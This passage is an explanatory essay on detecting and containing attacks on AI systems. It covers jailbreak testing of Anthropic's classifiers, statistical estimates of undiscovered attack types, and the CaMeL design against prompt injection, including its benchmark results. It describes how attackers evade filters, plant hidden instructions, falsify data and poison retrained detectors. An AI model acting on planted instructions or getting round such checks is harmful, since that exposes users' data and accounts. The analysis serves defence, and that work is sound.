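In Anthropic's public test in February 2025, no attacks succeeded in the first five days, but some did later. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts did, with a lot of work and automated tools. In both cases, whether people found an attack depended on how hard they looked.

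If *n* independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. The final system had no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which gives a limit of about 1.5 per 100,000. However, real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, so even a very low rate of discovery might not be safe.

Designers can also build the same assumptions into the detector and its tests. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of training, but they had assembled the test themselves. Using both people and software to search for attacks helps, though less if both are given the same target. In the prompt-injection competition, people succeeded where the automated search had failed.

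The programmer Simon Willison criticised Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Nine reports on the prototype contained reasonably detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues chose this focus because an amateur would need many reliable answers to make a weapon. This makes sense for weapons, but not for a threat such as malware, where one success may be enough.

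The reward also limits the search. Testers of the prototype could be paid once the answers they obtained were half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. In a later round, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000, but a well-funded attacker could spend far more.

Some gaps lie outside the detector, so adversarial training can't fix them. One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype worked only because a programming error let text through after the classifier had flagged it. A larger gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had left its biological weapons classifiers off for these chats over 11 months.

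A different kind of detector can reveal misses that testers didn't think to look for. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation immediately after replying. They report that since June these self-assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude any misuse that classifier missed.

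### Estimating what nobody has found

Defenders can try to estimate how much they have missed from how often their finds repeat. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Sort *N* successful attacks into types, and let *f*₁ be the number of types that occur exactly once. The chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new type is then about

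*f*₁/*N*.

We can see why by removing one attack from the collection and checking whether its type still appears among the rest. It doesn't if the attack was the only one of its type, which is true of *f*₁ of the *N* attacks.

Suppose testers make 20,000 attempts, of which 200 succeed. The successes fall into 30 types, including 12 that occur once and 6 that occur twice. The estimate is 12/200, so about 6% of further successes should be of a new type. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of types still unfound:

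*f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 144/12 = 12,

where *f*₂ is the number of types that occur twice.

Suppose the defender repairs all 30 known types perfectly without opening new gaps. The testers' success rate would fall to about 6% of its previous level, from 1% of attempts to 0.06%. Someone who made 5,000 similar, independent attempts would still have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

The estimate depends on what counts as a type. The nine attackers in the Go experiments all used the cyclic attack. If that is one type, *f*₁ is 0 and the estimated chance of a new type is 0%. If each variation is a separate type, *f*₁ is 9 and the estimate is 100%. The second count would have been the better guide, because the defender kept losing to new variations, but a person looking at the games would probably have chosen the first. The formula is also no use for very small samples. Anthropic's final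 system had one serious weakness, for which the formula gives 1/1, or 100%.

The estimate also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as past ones, and an adaptive attacker breaks this assumption. In the example, 94% of the testers' successes came from types they found more than once. An attacker who learns that the defender has repaired those types will put all their effort into the rest. The 6% describes what the testers would find if they carried on as before, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker who deliberately looks elsewhere would find.

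Repair can change the distribution as well. In the game with three malware families, the first detector covers A and B, so the first 100 successful attacks all belong to C. No type occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next attack is a new type is zero. The company then covers C and drops A, so the next successful attack must belong to A, a type it has never recorded.

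## How should a defence be built around a detector that will miss some attacks?

A defence should limit the damage a missed attack can do, so that safety doesn't depend on recognising every attack. The detector can then stop common attacks with little effort, make others harder to carry out and give investigators leads. Limiting damage works for malware and for AI assistants that read untrusted messages, although it makes the protected systems less useful. It works less well for spam, fraud and published text, where the detector is often the only safeguard.

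### What missed attacks cost

If attackers make *N* attempts a year, the detector's miss rate is *m*, and each miss does damage *D* on average, the expected yearly loss is

*L* = *N* × *m* × *D*.

Repairing the detector lowers *m*, and query limits can lower *N*. Containment limits what an attack can do once it is past the detector, which lowers *D*.

In this invented example, each miss costs $1,000.

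| Attack family | Attempts | Miss rate | Misses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 4% | 20 | $20,000 |
| B | 300 | 20% | 60 | $60,000 |
| C | 200 | 30% | 60 | $60,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14% | 140 | $140,000 |

Halving the miss rate for family C saves $30,000, half of the loss from that family, while halving the damage from every miss saves $70,000, half of the total loss.

Containment still reduces the loss more than better detection does if attackers adapt. If they all use family C, the loss is $300,000. If the defender halves that family's miss rate to 15%, the attackers switch to family B and the loss falls only to $200,000. Halving the damage from each missed attack instead lowers the loss to $150,000, and the attackers gain nothing by switching families.

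But if containment wastes $50,000 of staff time a year, it saves a net $20,000 in the original example, and a free repair to the detector would be better.

The formula assumes that losses add up, but sometimes the first success does all the damage, as when an attacker steals a whole customer database. With 500 independent attempts and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%. Halving the miss rate lowers that chance only to 91.8%. Splitting the database so that one break-in exposes half of it would reduce the loss much more.

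### Limiting damage without recognising the attack

The usual containment measures work whether or not anyone notices the attack, but each can fail in its own way.

| Measure | What it does | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives each person or program only the access it needs | Someone has to keep the permissions up to date | The attacker misuses the access that remains |
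| Allow-list | Permits only named programs, recipients or actions | Harmless new ones have to wait for approval | The attacker finds a harmful use for something on the list |
| Isolation | Runs risky files away from anything valuable | Work is slower, and people have to move results across the barrier | The barrier has a flaw, or someone carries the attack across it |
| Confirmation | Asks a person before an action that nobody can undo | Interruptions | People approve requests out of habit |
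| Backups and recovery | Restores what an attack destroyed | Storage, rehearsals and the loss of recent work | The attacker destroys the backups too, or steals data, which no backup can undo |

David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, passes on a simple version of least privilege for AI assistants. When a language model processes something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its payment system, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to use it either. The drawback is that the assistant then can't pay an invoice that arrives by email.

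Asking the user to confirm suits actions like payments. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, and suggests that training models to do this for sensitive operations could be an effective defence. It would work best if the assistant rarely asked. If an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one in 10,000 of those requests is malicious, its user will see a malicious one about every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

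### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a containment design that protects AI assistants against prompt injection. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older database weakness in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately. David C points out that a language model has no such separation inside it, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. CaMeL therefore creates the separation outside the model.

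It builds on a proposal that Willison made in 2023 to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the process:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It never sees untrusted content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and operates the tools, such as email.
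3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a "quarantined" model reads the text and returns a value. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from a value inherits its labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, a short handwritten policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. The plan has three steps: read the chat, extract the address and send the message. An attacker has posted a hidden instruction in the chat to send out the company's accounts. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address, and no step in the plan sends the accounts.

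The attacker could still get the model to return a false address, which would send the meeting time to the wrong person. A policy that accepts only recipients the user has named would prevent this, but it would also block the task when nobody is attacking, because Bob's real address comes from the chat too.

### What CaMeL stops and which tasks it loses

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, office, travel and chat systems. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, each paired with nine attacks, and compared it with their own assistant, Randori. They ran every task three times. The table covers two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, and includes only the attacked runs that finished.

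| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 67% | 71% | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 75% | 65% | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

Separating the two models alone stopped nearly every attack. Adding the policies stopped the few that remained, but the assistant then completed only a little over half as many tasks. Because there were so few different tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by roughly 19 to 27 percentage points either way. The attacks were also easy to contain. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the task would never use.

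Containment also produces false positives. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49 tasks and blocked at least 17 for breaking a policy. Most of the other failures happened because the model wrote a plan that wouldn't complete the task, which a stronger model might avoid.

*AutoDojo* tested ten defences against attackers who adapted. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

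CaMeL has most trouble with tasks where the assistant can't know what to do until it has read something, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. AgentDojo understates this problem, because only six of its tasks require the assistant to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require such changes, and their web pages and messages include instructions the assistant needs to follow. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended assistant. Two learned filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, removed so many useful instructions that the assistant completed almost none of the tasks.

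Assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen seem an even worse fit, since they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write much longer plans, with a branch for each situation it could predict. Each plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when given five attempts at each. These results are better than one might expect from an assistant that plans without seeing the screen, but few people would accept them for everyday work.

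### Gaps in the design and attempts to fix them

Several groups found weaknesses in CaMeL in 2026. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that its protection can fail when one assistant passes work to another. Even if both assistants keep data and instructions apart, the second treats the first's whole message as an instruction from its user, including any untrusted data in it. The paper's modified version, multi-CaMeL, sends data through a separate channel, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

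They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several assistants. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against one model, GPT-5.5, even with no defence, so the test can't show how well the repair would work against stronger attacks. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so better planning may reduce how much this kind of containment lowers task completion.

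Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak from CaMeL. If a plan changes a value only when some secret fact is true, an unchanged value also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL labels the value only when it changes. CaMeL also retries after a policy blocks a plan, and each refusal can reveal a little more. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already called for a computer-checked proof that secret data can't affect public outputs without permission. Garby and colleagues supplied such a proof for the language that Randori uses, but not for CaMeL.

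CaMeL's policies and labels also have weaknesses. The policies check one action at a time, so they can't easily enforce a rule such as "close every incident ticket you open". *CaMeLoT* adds a program that checks the whole plan before anything runs. It caught all seven of the unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote for a simulated security team, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This is more a demonstration than a fair test, because they chose rules that CaMeL can't express. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against an attack that falsifies data. CaMeL reduced the attack's success rate only from 49.1% to 25.0%, or to 23.1% with policies, partly because the software lost track of some labels.

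Programmers can fix lost labels permanently, an advantage over filters that an attacker can evade by rewording. But some gaps are part of the design. For example, Foerster and colleagues used deceptive items on a web page to make an assistant follow a harmful branch already in its plan.

Both attacks that beat Randori targeted a task in which the user asked it to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the bill. Randori can carry out such a request only because its plans can specify in advance certain data to trust. Without that option the attack failed, but Randori couldn't pay a genuine bill either. A bill's origin doesn't show whether it is genuine, so the defender has to refuse such tasks, ask the user each time or try to recognise false bills.

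### What remains for the detector

Even a detector with blind spots can stop the many attacks that nobody has adapted to evade it. Fewer files then need a slow test in isolation, and users see fewer malicious requests for confirmation. Attackers who want to get past the detector have to spend time or money on new versions of their attacks.

A detector's alerts can also lead investigators to attacks it missed. If it flags one malicious message, they can check everything else from that sender. Containment also provides leads, since an assistant that suddenly tries to use a forbidden tool may be under attack. David C recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

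*Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes combining the two by tightening or relaxing the restrictions according to the assessed risk. Tightening them when a detector raises an alarm makes sense, but if the risk assessment depends on the detector, relaxing them when there is no alarm would be a mistake, because attacks the detector misses would then face the weakest restrictions.

### Setting the threshold by reviewers' capacity

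If people review every alert, the threshold should produce no more alerts than they can handle. With *H* harmless inputs and *A* attacks a day, a false-positive rate *f* and a miss rate *m*, the number of alerts is

*H* × *f* + *A* × (1 − *m*).

The table applies this to the earlier example of a million files a day, 1,000 of them malicious. It assumes a reviewer can check 100 alerts a day and costs $400. The last column shows the cost of the extra reviewers divided by the number of extra attacks caught.

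| Threshold | Alerts a day | Reviewers | Attacks caught | Cost per additional attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1,799 | 18 | 800 | $9 |
| Middle | 10,940 | 110 | 950 | $245 |
| Lower | 50,930 | 510 | 980 | $5,333 |

If each miss does $400 of damage, the company should hire 110 reviewers and use the middle threshold. But if containment halves the damage to $200, the extra reviewers cost more than they save, and the higher threshold is better. A company should therefore decide on containment before setting the threshold.

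A company with a fixed team of 18 can set its threshold without knowing the miss rate. It can rank a typical day's files by score and use the 1,800th file's score as the threshold. It should then raise the threshold somewhat, to leave room for busy days and for attackers who flood the queue with decoys. It can also block the highest-scoring files automatically, as long as false alarms are rare among them.

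Reviewers should spend some time on files that the detector passed, but picking them at random turns up very few attacks. At the higher threshold, only about one passed file in 5,000 is malicious, so a reviewer who checks 100 a day would find one about every 50 days. Reports of damage and blocked actions are better places to start.

### Official advice

Before AI assistants were common, Hoffman (2021), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued for limited reliance on detectors in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*. Because of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, Hoffman recommended limiting the effects of failures and combining detectors with other tools. An attacker has to succeed at several steps, so a detector can safely miss attacks that another defence will stop. Microsoft's antivirus service already worked this way, using three monotonic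 models alongside other defences.

Attackers can poison a detector that is retrained on newly received data. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attackers who sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter, and others who submitted altered ransomware to VirusTotal so that products would misclassify that family. Cleaning the training data works best when the attacker controls a large share of it, and less well against a subtle attack. A company that retrains its detector on its reviewers' decisions should therefore also keep a set of test files that outsiders can't influence.

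In an article the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model and that restrict what the system can do. David C also cautions against relying on filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. The article adds that a language model may be unsuitable for the task if the remaining risk is too high.

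NIST's countermeasures for poisoning mostly apply to the training data and the model, while David C's apply to the system around the model. A defender who retrains a detector and connects an assistant to real tools needs both kinds.

### When the detector is the only control

Defenders can't always contain an attack, because sometimes the harm comes through the service's basic function. Relying on containment could then mean shutting the service down. An email provider has to deliver messages from strangers, and an unwanted advertisement does harm when someone reads it. A bank has to let customers pay people they have never paid before. Once a false story or a machine-written review is online, readers may act on it before anyone takes it down.

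This objection is strong for ordinary spam. Each miss takes the reader a few seconds to deal with, and spam is so common that a filter with a modest miss rate still saves a lot of time. Even a large blind spot may be tolerable until the provider fixes it. The objection is weaker when a message carries malware or asks for a password, because isolation and limited access can then reduce the damage.

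A bank can delay the first payment to a new recipient, or cap its size, whatever score the detector gives it. But delays annoy honest customers, and a criminal can split a large theft into payments below the cap. If the bank delays only payments the detector flags, it annoys fewer people but gives no protection against thefts the detector misses.

Defenders have the fewest options against machine-written text. A university can reduce the damage from undetected essays only by giving essays less weight and setting more work under supervision, because it can't restrict what an essay can do. Those measures change what the university teaches and tests.

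The objection also applies to AI assistants when users let the text an assistant reads determine what it does. In *AutoDojo*'s tests with GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks got past the PIGuard filter 17% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54% when the action depended on outside text. The filter therefore did worst on the tasks that containment is most likely to block. Until someone finds a better design, users have to either approve those actions themselves or accept the risk that an attacker will choose them.
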